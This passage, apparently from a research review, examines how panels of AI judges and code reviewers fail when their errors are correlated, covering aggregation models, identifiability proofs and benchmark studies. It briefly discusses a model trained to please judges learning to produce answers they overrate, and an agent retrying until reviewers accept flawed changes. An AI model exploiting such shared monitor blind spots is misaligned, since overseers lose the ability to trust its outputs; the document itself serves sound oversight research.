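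To find the groups, Jaffe and colleagues use a property of independent judges that requires at least four of them. If rᵢⱼ is the covariance between judges i and j, the products r₁₂r₃₄, r₁₃r₂₄ and r₁₄r₂₃ are equal when the judges' errors are independent. Suppose a fourth judge with an accuracy of 0.75 joins the three in the example. With independent errors, each product is 0.096. If judges 2 and 3 instead agree on 80% of the items, r₂₃ rises from 0.24 to 0.60 and r₁₄r₂₃ rises to 0.24, while the other two products stay the same.

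With four judges we can detect a problem that we couldn't with three, but we can't locate it, because shared errors between judges 1 and 4 could have raised the same product. A fifth judge would let us locate it. For a large panel, Jaffe and colleagues score each pair by adding up such discrepancies over all the other judges, then group judges with high pairwise scores. They apply Dawid-Skene methods first within each group, to estimate its source's answer, and then across the sources, to estimate the truth.

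They tested this on the DREAM challenge, in which about a hundred programs from different laboratories looked for cancer mutations in DNA. The table gives the balanced error, the average of a method's error rates on the two kinds of item.

| Method | Dataset S1 | Dataset S2 | Dataset S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.8% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| Dawid-Skene, with a spectral start | 1.7% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
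| Independence model given the true accuracies | 1.7% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Grouped model | 1.6% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Best single program | 1.7% | 1.8% | 2.5% |

Giving the independence model every program's true accuracy (third row) did not improve it at all, so the model was held back by counting related votes as separate evidence. Even so, Dawid-Skene easily beat the majority vote on all three datasets. The grouped model did better still, though the best single program beat it on S2. An overseer without labels would not have known which program that was.

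Finding the groups gets harder as they grow. In a simulation with 20 classifiers, the grouped model's results were close to the best possible when the related group had six members or fewer. With more than six, the model began to put classifiers in the wrong groups.

The method also needs several independent sources. If all the judges draw on one source, the model cannot distinguish that source from the truth and will treat the source's mistakes as correct verdicts. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, object that language models rarely fall into separate groups, because their training data, designs and prompts overlap in many ways at once.

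### Links between every pair of judges

Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore allow a direct link between any two judges. Their Ising model, a type of model that physicists developed to describe magnets, gives the probability of a set of votes when the correct verdict is y as proportional to

exp(Σⱼ hⱼJⱼ + Σⱼ<ₖ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ).

Here Jⱼ is 1 if judge j flags the item and 0 if it does not. The number hⱼ sets how readily judge j flags, and the coupling Wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k tend to flag the same items. In the simpler version of the model, only the h values depend on whether the item is flawed. The couplings then cancel out of Bayes' rule, leaving an ordinary weighted vote whose weights already account for them.

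In the fuller version, the couplings also depend on the truth, so the pattern of agreement is evidence about it. Modelling the two code reviewers would require this version, because their errors are correlated on flawed changes but not on sound ones.

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that ignoring such patterns can cause errors that persist however many judges vote. In their example, the judges vote almost as a block on items of one class and split more evenly on items of the other. The block is usually right, but when it is wrong, an independence model treats the lopsided vote as overwhelming evidence for the wrong verdict. The correct model recognises the class from the lopsidedness alone. If half the items belong to the first class and the block is wrong on a fifth of them, then with an unlimited number of judges the independence model will still err on 10% of all items, while the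 correct model's error rate will fall to zero.

In the experiments, six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, judged whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a summary was factually correct. The fitting algorithm used no labels.

| Accuracy | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
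| Ising model, same couplings for both classes | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Ising model, separate couplings | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

With separate couplings, the Ising model gains seven or eight points over the weighted vote on every task, which is a lot for a method that uses only the votes. The result for summaries is still poor, since about half of them were correct and guessing would therefore score about 0.50.

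The Ising model needs many judges and items. By the same count as before, the version with separate couplings has 31 unknowns with five judges, the most their votes can determine, so it needs at least five judges. The model also assumes that links between pairs of judges explain all the dependence. The proofs assume that the overseer knows the true couplings, but in practice the overseer has to estimate them with an approximate form of EM. Balasubramanian and colleagues have not yet shown when those estimates lead to the correct rule.

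### Separating quality from shared biases

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models the sources of shared bias, such as a preference for long answers, as hidden factors, or confounders, alongside the true quality of an answer.

CARE starts from the inverse of the judges' covariance matrix, which describes how each pair of judges is related after accounting for the other judges' scores. It splits this matrix into a sparse part, for direct links between a few pairs of judges, and a low-rank part, for a few hidden factors that affect many judges. One version, CARE-SVD, treats the strongest hidden factor as quality. Another, CARE-Tensor, uses the sparse part to find three groups of judges that are independent of one another once quality and the confounder are fixed. It then solves for the factors much as Dawid-Skene does with three judges.

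Zhao and colleagues tested both on panels of 11 to 20 small language models, with at most 14 billion parameters each. CARE-SVD had the lowest error on each of six datasets of numerical scores. Its largest improvement over a majority vote, a crude way to combine scores, was 26.8%, on the UltraFeedback dataset. Its error there was about 8% lower than the best alternative's.

In six more datasets, the judges chose between two verdicts. In Civil Comments, they decided whether a comment was toxic. In the other five, they compared two responses, for example judging which was better (PKU-Better) or safer (PKU-Safer).

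| Accuracy | Chatbot Arena | Civil Comments | PKU-Better | PKU-Safer | SHP | Summarize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 51.7% | 69.1% | 70.1% | 69.8% | 62.6% | 60.0% |
| Dawid-Skene | 54.6% | 73.5% | 55.1% | 54.8% | 61.2% | 70.5% |
| CARE-SVD | 58.0% | 77.8% | 69.1% | 69.0% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| CARE-Tensor | 56.4% | 74.9% | 77.9% | 73.1% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

Dawid-Skene beat the majority vote on three datasets and lost on three. On the two PKU datasets it lost by about 15 points and did little better than chance, so the failure in the three-judge example may also occur on real data. CARE-Tensor beat both methods on all six datasets. CARE-SVD was less dependable, and on SHP it did worse than both Dawid-Skene and the majority vote.

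The hidden factors sometimes have a plausible meaning. When the judges scored peer reviews of scientific papers, one confounder correlated with review length at 0.49. CARE-Tensor also helped against empty answers that AI judges mistakenly mark correct. By majority vote, the panel accepted 67% of answers consisting only of "Thought process:", while CARE-Tensor accepted none. For "Step by step", the rate fell only from 57% to 39%.

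CARE still needs a way to identify which of its hidden factors is quality. Zhao and colleagues argue that quality should produce the strongest variation shared by all the judges, while a bias is usually weaker or limited to some of them. If every judge cared more about length than about correctness, this rule would identify length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the rule is in doubt, but then the method no longer relies on votes alone.

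### Is a wrong model better than trusting one judge?

Defenders of the simple independence model can reply that it is better than the usual alternative, in which an overseer without an answer key may be tempted to treat the strongest judge's verdicts as the truth and score the other judges against them. In a 1988 review of medical measurement, Walter and Irwig warn that the same temptation, to assume that a senior clinician is always right, biases the estimated error rates of everyone else.

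Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*. They simulated five tests for an infection on 500 people, repeating the simulation 1,000 times for each pattern of dependence. Four of the tests were blood tests whose errors could be related. The fifth, a bacterial culture, was independent of them and almost never gave a false positive, but it typically detected only 65% of infections.

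Treating the culture as perfect made the blood tests look 10 to 20 points less accurate on healthy people than they were, and the 95% intervals for that accuracy never contained the true value. The independence model's intervals contained it about 95% of the time, even when the blood tests' errors were related. Keddie and colleagues conclude that wrongly assuming independence is much better than wrongly assuming that one test is perfect.

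The independence model did make one serious mistake, which was to underestimate the culture's accuracy on healthy people when the blood tests tended to miss the same infected people. Its intervals for that accuracy contained the true value in only 8% of simulations. As in the three-judge example, the model attributed disagreements to errors by the independent member of the panel. Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence even when researchers are unsure it exists, because doing so reduces precision only slightly.

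The defence also depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. In the main simulation, the blood tests' errors on infected people had a correlation of about 0.17. If judges 2 and 3 had that error correlation, the independence model would estimate the three accuracies at 0.82, 0.87 and 0.75, all within eight percentage points of the true values. Treating judge 2's votes as the truth would be much worse, because it would give accuracies of 0.74 for judge 1 and 1 for judge 2.

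With a correlation of 0.49, the independence model is off by 12 to 17 points. An overseer who treated judge 1's votes as the truth would then do better, estimating 0.74 for judge 2 and 0.66 for judge 3 and ranking all three correctly. But the overseer would need a reason from outside the votes to trust judge 1, because the votes make judge 1 look like the worst of the three.

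## The case that votes alone cannot reveal shared errors

In the three-judge example, two judges that shared mistakes made the best judge look like the worst. Better models of the votes can reduce such errors, but sceptics argue that no method can rule them out, because the same votes always fit several sets of correct answers.

Take the two code reviewers whose errors on flawed changes have a correlation of 0.5. On average, they both flag about 74 of the 1,000 changes, disagree on 102 and both accept 824. Each of these explanations would produce those numbers:

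| Explanation | Flawed changes | Flawed changes that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| Two slightly better reviewers with independent errors | 100 | 2 |
| The assumed reviewers, with correlated errors | 100 | 12 |
| The assumed reviewers, plus 100 flaws of a kind that neither can recognise | 200 | 112 |

In the last row, 100 more of the changes that both reviewers accept contain, say, a new type of security hole. The reviewers treat these changes as sound, so the votes stay the same. By this reasoning, anywhere from none to all of the 824 jointly accepted changes could be flawed. Reviewing a million changes would tell the overseer the agreement rate almost exactly, but all three explanations would still fit it.

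Gorbett and colleagues prove a version of this for pairs of opposite claims, where exactly one claim in each pair is true. Swapping which claim is true can turn correct agreement into a shared error without changing any verdict. Without labels, the only upper limit on false agreement is therefore the rate at which both models accept the same claim. In their tests of 15 open-weight models, the median limit ranged from 71% to 94% across datasets, while the median rate of false agreement ranged from 2% to 33%.

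### How much error two judges can share

Knowing each judge's error rate narrows the range, but often not by much. As in the example of the two reviewers, the rate of false agreement depends on the judges' miss rates, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation ρ of their errors on flawed items:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

This follows from the definition of correlation. The covariance of the two error indicators is FA − p₁p₂, and dividing it by the product of their standard deviations, the two square roots, gives ρ.

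The error rates also set limits on FA, called Fréchet bounds:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

The judges cannot both miss a flaw more often than the better judge misses one. The lower limit on how often both miss a flaw is above zero only for poor judges. For example, if two judges each miss 60% of flaws, both must miss the same flaw in at least 20% of cases.

If two judges have error rates of 10% and 5%, their false-agreement rate would be 0.5% if their errors were independent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 5%. An overseer who knew both error rates exactly but assumed independence could therefore underestimate false agreement by a factor of ten. At the 5% limit, the worse judge shares every error the better judge makes, yet the correlation between their errors is only 0.69 because judges with different error rates cannot make exactly the same errors.

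Coverage is the share of the better judge's errors that the other judge exposes by disagreeing:

C = 1 − FA / min(p₁, p₂).

Each code reviewer misses 20 of the 100 flaws. If their errors are independent, the other reviewer catches 16 of those 20, so coverage, the share of one reviewer's misses that the other catches, is 0.8. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the other catches only 8, and coverage falls to 0.4. For two judges with the same error rate p and error correlation ρ, coverage is (1 − p)(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 always gives half the coverage of independent errors.

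Low coverage also occurs in practice. JEV's coverage of GPT-6's errors on JudgeBench was 0.38. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true claims from false ones using models' internal activations. Coverage averaged 0.39 and 0.43 with two kinds of probe, so more than half of the better probe's errors caused no disagreement.

Calculating coverage requires labels. An overseer without them might estimate the error rates with the Dawid-Skene model and use the lower rate as a ceiling on false agreement. When Gorbett and colleagues did this for the models' own answers, actual false agreement exceeded the estimated ceiling in 132 of 379 comparisons. On film reviews, it exceeded the ceiling in 51 of 78. As in the three-judge example, the Dawid-Skene model counted shared errors as evidence of accuracy.

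#### Why pairwise correlations are not enough for a panel

Larger panels add another unknown, the co-failure rate, which is the share of items on which every member is wrong. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the judges' error rates and pairwise correlations together do not determine this rate.

Suppose three judges each miss 20% of flaws, and any two of them both miss 4%, the rate expected if each pair's errors were independent. If the errors of all three were fully independent, all three would miss 0.8% of flaws. But the same pairwise figures are consistent with any rate from 0 to 4%. At the upper limit, whenever two judges miss a flaw, the third misses it too.

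In Chen's data, 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair predicted 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 17 such failures, but the gap is still a reason to be cautious about methods, such as the Ising model, that explain all dependence through pairs of judges. Assuming full independence can underestimate shared errors by much more. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected under independence.

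### Scores have the same problem

Judges that give numerical scores provide more information than a pass or a flag, so one might hope that scores would reveal shared errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, by Afrin and Shihab, shows that they do not. It writes judge j's score for an answer as

rⱼ = q + bⱼ + eⱼ,

where q is the answer's true quality, bⱼ is how generous the judge is on that question in general, and eⱼ is an error that varies from answer to answer. In the simplest case, eⱼ = c + uⱼ, where c is an error common to all the judges and uⱼ is judge j's own.

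Averaging the scores of J judges reduces their individual errors but leaves the common one untouched. If the individual errors are independent and equally large, the variance of the average error is

Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Disagreement, measured as the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean, behaves in the opposite way. If the judges are equally generous, its expected value is

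((J − 1)/J) Var(u).

The common error does not appear in this formula, because it moves every score by the same amount.

Two hypothetical panels each have four judges, and each judge's errors have a variance of 1.2. In the first panel, 1.0 of that variance comes from an error all the judges share and 0.2 from individual errors. The expected disagreement is 0.15, and the average score has an error variance of 1.05. In the second panel, all the errors are individual. The expected disagreement is six times as high, at 0.9, but the average score has an error variance of 0.3. An overseer who chose the panel with less disagreement would therefore get the less accurate average score.

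#### The identification proof

An overseer might still hope to estimate the common error in some cleverer way. Afrin and Shihab's proof that the scores cannot reveal it takes only a few lines:

1. Choose any amount h for each answer, positive or negative, so that the amounts average to zero over the possible answers.
2. Add h to the answer's true quality.
3. Subtract h from every judge's error on that answer.

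The two changes cancel, so every score stays the same, and so does anything an overseer could calculate from the scores. But the common error has changed by h. Since h was arbitrary, the scores are compatible with any pattern of common error.

Suppose three judges give answer A scores of 8, 7 and 6, and answer B scores of 4, 5 and 6. Two explanations are:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' scores | 8, 7, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |
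| First explanation: true quality | 7 | 5 |
| First explanation: common error | 0 | 0 |
| Second explanation: true quality | 5 | 7 |
| Second explanation: common error | +2 | −2 |

In both explanations, the judges' individual errors are +1, 0 and −1 for A, and −1, 0 and +1 for B. In the first, the panel correctly prefers A. In the second, B is better and the judges all share a bias, perhaps towards longer answers. Adding judges with the same bias would not help, because their average would still be 7 for A and 5 for B.

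### Searching for high scores

Shared errors do more damage when a system uses the judges' scores to choose among many answers. The highest-scoring answer may be the best one, or it may be one that the judges overrate. Having more answers to choose from increases the chance that one of them benefits from an error all the judges share.

Afrin and Shihab analyse a system that generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. They assume that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v, where v describes the panel's average error. The expected amount by which the panel overrates the chosen answer is then at most

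b̄ + √(2v log K),

where b̄ is the judges' average generosity on that question and log is the natural logarithm. Generosity raises every candidate's score equally, so it does not affect the choice. The expected loss in quality, compared with choosing the best candidate, is at most twice the square-root term. This is because the chosen answer scored at least as high as the best one, so any shortfall in its quality must come from the difference between the panel's errors on the two answers.

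The table shows the square-root term for a choice among 32 answers, measured in standard deviations of a single judge's error.

| Judges | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 2.08 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 1.92 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.86 |

If the judges' errors are independent, the overseer can lower the limit as far as they like by adding judges. But even an unlimited number of judges would lower it by less than a third if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

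The square root of log K grows so slowly that raising the number of candidates from 32 to about a million would only double the limit. But the result requires the judges' errors to keep the same distribution throughout the search. A model trained to please the judges may learn to produce the kinds of answers they overrate most, and Afrin and Shihab's guarantee does not cover that case.

Searching works differently when the judge only passes or fails answers, because no passing answer can score higher than another. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that if the attempts are independent, making more of them does not change the share of accepted answers that are correct. More attempts do make up for correct answers that the judge wrongly rejects.

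The number of attempts still affects how many flawed answers get through. Suppose a coding agent faces hard tasks on which 90% of its attempts are flawed, and it keeps trying until both code reviewers accept. If the reviewers' errors on flawed attempts had a correlation of 0.5, 54% of accepted attempts would be flawed, compared with 29% if their errors were independent. At that correlation, 11% of tasks would end with an accepted but flawed change if the agent had one attempt per task, compared with 49% if it had up to ten.

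### Simulations and tests on real judges

Afrin and Shihab first checked their limits in simulations with 120 combinations of panel size, error correlation and number of candidates. The limits held in every case, but some were very loose, and the average loss in quality never exceeded 12% of its limit. The simulated errors followed the normal distribution that the theory allows for, so these results test the mathematics, not how well it fits real judges.

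Afrin and Shihab then used reward models, which are judges trained to give numerical scores. When small language models generated 32 answers to each question, moving from one judge to four reduced the overrating of the chosen answer by 33% for one generator and 46% for the other, but reduced the loss in quality by only 10% and 16%, respectively. The four judges reduced error variance about as much as 1.5 independent judges would have. However, the study measured true quality with another reward model, whose errors would look like errors shared by the whole panel.

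Another test avoided this problem by using school mathematics questions with known answers. For about 37% of the 120 test questions, at least one of the 32 candidate answers was correct. Choosing the candidate with the highest average score from five judges gave a correct answer on only 10% of the questions, which was 2.8 percentage points better than using one judge, on average. No more elaborate way of combining the scores, including CARE-SVD, did detectably better than the plain average. The generator was very weak, solving about 3% of questions per attempt, so the results may not carry over to stronger systems.

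Afrin and Shihab also tried using disagreement to choose training examples. Over three training runs, a model trained on the questions that divided the judges most scored slightly higher than one trained on random questions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Three runs are too few to show whether the method works.

### What an overseer can still learn

The proofs rule out certainty from votes alone, but they still allow a useful estimate based on assumptions the overseer has good reason to accept. Even a weak assumption can help a lot.

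Suppose the overseer of the two code reviewers knew only that each catches at least 75% of flaws. Each would then catch at least three flaws for every one it missed. They share the most misses when they catch exactly the same flaws, because a flaw that only one catches counts as a miss for the other. Since the reviewers agree in flagging only 74 changes, they can both miss at most 74/3, or about 25. This limit is about twice the true figure of 12 but far below 824, and it holds for any prevalence and any relationship between the reviewers' errors.

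*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) develops this approach more generally. It takes limits on the judges' accuracy from outside the votes and works out what those limits imply, without assuming anything about how the judges' errors depend on one another. The answer is usually a range rather than a single number.

The range is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. Under the explanation with 100 unrecognised flaws, each reviewer catches only 40% of all flaws, so the 75% assumption is false. A labelled sample would reveal this if it contained enough of those flaws and the labellers could recognise them. If the labellers missed the same flaws as the reviewers, the overseer would get a narrow but wrong range.

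*Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (2023) also uses Fréchet bounds, but starts from a model of how likely each answer is to be correct, given the votes. It proves how far errors in that model can shift the resulting limits. A user who could quantify the model's possible error could widen the limits to allow for it, but quantifying it would again take knowledge from outside the votes.

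Stronger assumptions can give precise and accurate estimates. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) predicted how often a majority of judges would be right when every judge was the same model. On one benchmark, predictions that assumed independence were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points. Allowing for a single error correlation reduced the median error to 0.8 points. Predicting this way requires the judges' average accuracy as well as the correlation, so an overseer would need some labels first.

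#### Replies from the other two camps

Corrada-Emmanuel replies that shared errors do not invalidate the alarm, because the sets of scores it checks include those with correlated errors. Corrada-Emmanuel compares the alarm to an error-correcting code, which detects some corrupted data but not all.

This is a good reason to believe the alarm when it sounds, but it doesn't show that the judges are reliable when the alarm is silent. As Corrada-Emmanuel points out, if two judges agree on everything, their votes can't rule out any evaluation of them. Both could be right every time, or wrong every time.

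Defenders of modelling can reply that the proof treats every possible common error as equally worth considering, though some are much more plausible than others. Afrin and Shihab allow for "additional structural assumptions". Zhao and colleagues make one such assumption when they identify quality as the strongest shared variation.

They also tested CARE-SVD on a known shared bias, using answers that another research team had altered by adding either emojis and formatting or a fake citation, without changing the substance. On a ten-point scale, the emojis and formatting moved the simple average of the judges' scores by 0.51 points and CARE-SVD's estimate by 0.38. The fake citations moved them by 0.33 and 0.23. CARE-SVD therefore removed some of the shared error without labels, but most of it remained.

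Medical researchers have long relied on outside knowledge in the same situation. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses earlier evidence about the standard test's accuracy to estimate models that have too many unknowns for the data alone to determine. In its simulations, ignoring the dependence between the two tests made the new one look more useful than it was.

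*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends using knowledge of how tests work to decide which ones are related. For example, two tests that measure the same biomarker are likely to fail on the same patients. This advice is harder to apply to AI judges, because an overseer may know that two models have different developers without knowing whether they overlook the same bugs.

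## How often AI models make the same mistakes

An overseer cannot tell from the judges' votes alone how correlated their errors are, but researchers with an answer key can measure this. Software engineers faced the same problem forty years ago, when they hoped to build reliable systems by comparing the outputs of several independently written programs.

### Programs written by different people

In N-version programming, several people write the same program from one specification, and the system runs every version and uses the majority output. Some engineers also saw it as a way to test software without an answer key, by assuming that any output two versions agreed on was correct. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), cost was a major obstacle, and people have started experimenting with many versions again because language models write them cheaply.

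Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether an object was a threat. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million tests.

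Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed at once. Even at the highest failure rates those figures allow, the chance of eight independent programs failing together at least once in a million tests would be less than one in a billion.

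The experiment counted any discrepancy in 241 outputs as a failure, so eight failing programs did not necessarily give the same wrong result, and comparing their outputs might still have raised an alarm. Knight and Leveson also point out in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they examined only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures, so the experiment doesn't show that extra versions are useless.

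Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how people who never communicate can end up with correlated errors. In terms of code review, let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen judge misses a particular flaw. Two judges chosen independently both miss it with probability θ². If p is the average of θ over all flaws, the rate at which both miss a flaw is

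E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ).

Two judges that share no training and have no contact can still make correlated errors, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose both judges always catch the easier half of the flaws, and each independently misses 40% of the harder half. Each judge then misses 20% of all flaws, and they both miss 8% (0.5 × 0.4²), compared with 4% if their errors were uncorrelated. The correlation between their errors is 0.25.

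The same reasoning shows that diversity helps when judges find different flaws hard. For two different kinds of judge, the covariance between θ₁ and θ₂ replaces the variance. If one kind misses 40% of the first half of the flaws and none of the second half, and the other does the reverse, they never miss the same flaw. Two judges from different developers may still find the same flaws hard.

### The same wrong answers

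Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. The Hugging Face leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

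When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. On Helm, the regression predicts 13.5 extra percentage points of agreement when two models are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, while a shared developer is associated with only 2 extra points. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy adds about 5 points, less than a shared developer (about 7) or a shared base architecture (about 8). *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in conventional programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but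 may leave the versions less diverse.

Shared wrong answers also distort results when one model grades another. When Kim and colleagues used a strong model's answers as the answer key, they overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because the key counted shared mistakes as correct, and underestimated the accuracy of models stronger than the one that supplied the key.

Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, though, because some wrong options are more plausible than others, and models that otherwise have little in common can choose the same one. Ding used a stricter baseline that preserved how often each model chose each wrong letter, so a shared tendency to choose option C would not count as a shared mistake. GPT-4.1 and three Claude models answered 46 questions from GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and gave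 the same wrong answer on 10 of them, about twice as many as the baseline predicted. GPT-4.1's overlap with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar (10 of 14), but its overlap with Claude Opus 4.7 (6 of 12) was not statistically significant.

A majority vote can also fail when a wrong answer is tempting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the 305 questions, but the majority was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

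None of these figures applies directly to the two code reviewers, because whenever both are wrong about the same change, they give the same verdict. The relevant measure for them is how often both are wrong.

### What nine judges are worth

Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measures how often nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, make the same mistakes. The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each item, 100 people had chosen a label, and the most common label counted as correct.

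The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel. If k judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of φ, the variance of their average error is (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k times that of one judge. For n independent judges it would be 1/n times. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average correlation on the main dataset, MNLI, was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. The first five alone were worth 1.96. With unlimited judges of the same kind, the total would approach 1/0.391, or about 2.6. By the same formula, two code reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 on flawed changes are worth 1.33 votes on those changes.

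Kohli also simulated judges that had the same error patterns but voted independently, allowing for some items being harder than others. The last row gives their predicted accuracy.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective votes | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
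| Vote weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Independent judges, predicted | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On the three language datasets, the majority vote fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of the prediction. Dawid-Skene closed about a tenth of the gap on AlphaNLI and none of it elsewhere. Weighting the votes by accuracy did no better, even though it used the labels to set the weights. The best single judge clearly beat the panel on three of the four datasets, but an overseer would need labels to identify that judge.

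The nine judges were still right more often when they all gave the same MNLI label (90.9% of the time) than when at least one dissented (63.1%). But if their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on only about 0.02% of unanimous items, not 9.1%. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors slightly, to 0.46.

Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation. The experiments support this for the methods in the table, but Kohli did not test the Ising model or CARE, which beat a simple vote by several points on other datasets. The effective number of votes describes the variance of a plain average and does not limit what a method could learn from the pattern of agreement.

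### When every model fails

The effective number of votes also depends only on pairs and, as Chen proved, pairwise correlations do not determine how often a whole panel fails. Here are two ways in which models A, B and C could be wrong on four yes-or-no questions:

| Question | Wrong in the first case | Wrong in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | C |
| 3 | A and C | B |
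| 4 | B and C | A |

In both cases, each model is wrong on half the questions and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, so every pairwise correlation is zero and the panel counts as three independent votes. But the co-failure rate is zero in the first case and 25% in the second, and the majority is right on one question in the first case and three in the second. The votes are split the same way in both cases, with all three models agreeing on question 1 and each other question having the same lone dissenter. The unanimous answer to question 1 is right in the first case and wrong in the second.

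The example is extreme, because each model does no better than a coin flip. The less extreme cases in the table below also diverge as the panel grows. In both, each judge misses 20% of flaws, and any two judges both miss 8%. In the middle column, every judge catches the easy half of the flaws and independently misses 40% of the rest. In the last column, no judge can find 5.9% of the flaws, and each independently misses 15% of the others.

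| Judges | All miss: half the flaws harder | All miss: some flaws impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.9% |

Nobody could tell these situations apart with only two judges, even with an answer key showing which verdicts were wrong, but with ten judges they differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

Chen's 67 models, which include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, show signs of the second pattern. On the mathematics benchmark, pairwise correlations predicted the rate of joint failure well for small groups of models, but the actual rate for all 67 was about 2.5 times the prediction. Chen attributes the excess to problems on which the models fail together. A system that chooses one of the models' answers, by voting or any other rule, is wrong whenever all of them are wrong, so its accuracy on this benchmark could be at most 94.8%. The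 best single model scored 83.6%.

An earlier version of Chen's analysis put the actual rate at which all 67 models fail at about 30 times the predicted rate, instead of 2.5 times. The prediction comes from a Gaussian copula, a statistical model in which each AI model has a hidden, normally distributed score on each problem and fails if the score is below a threshold. The calculation needs the correlation between the hidden scores, which averaged 0.78, but the earlier version used the correlation between the 0/1 errors, which averaged 0.53. This lowered the predicted rate from 2.1% to 0.16%, while the actual rate was 5.2%.

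This mistake is easy to repeat because most studies report the correlation between errors coded as 0 or 1. For the two code reviewers, a correlation of 0.5 between errors coded this way corresponds to about 0.75 between hidden scores. The corrected gap has a 90% interval from 1.7 to 3.4.

### One model asked many times

The simplest panel is a single model that answers the same question repeatedly. Ding analysed 265,000 such answers, which 53 people had collected from three GPT-4.1 models of different sizes. Each person collected 50 answers per question, using questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition.

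Agreement among the 50 answers only weakly predicted whether the most common one was right, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. The largest model, GPT-4.1, was the most consistent and benefited least. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of its answers agreed in 77% of cases. The most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, only slightly below the 52% error rate over all cases. Agreement was a more useful signal for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned step by step. Its error rate fell from 42% to 28% when agreement was strong.

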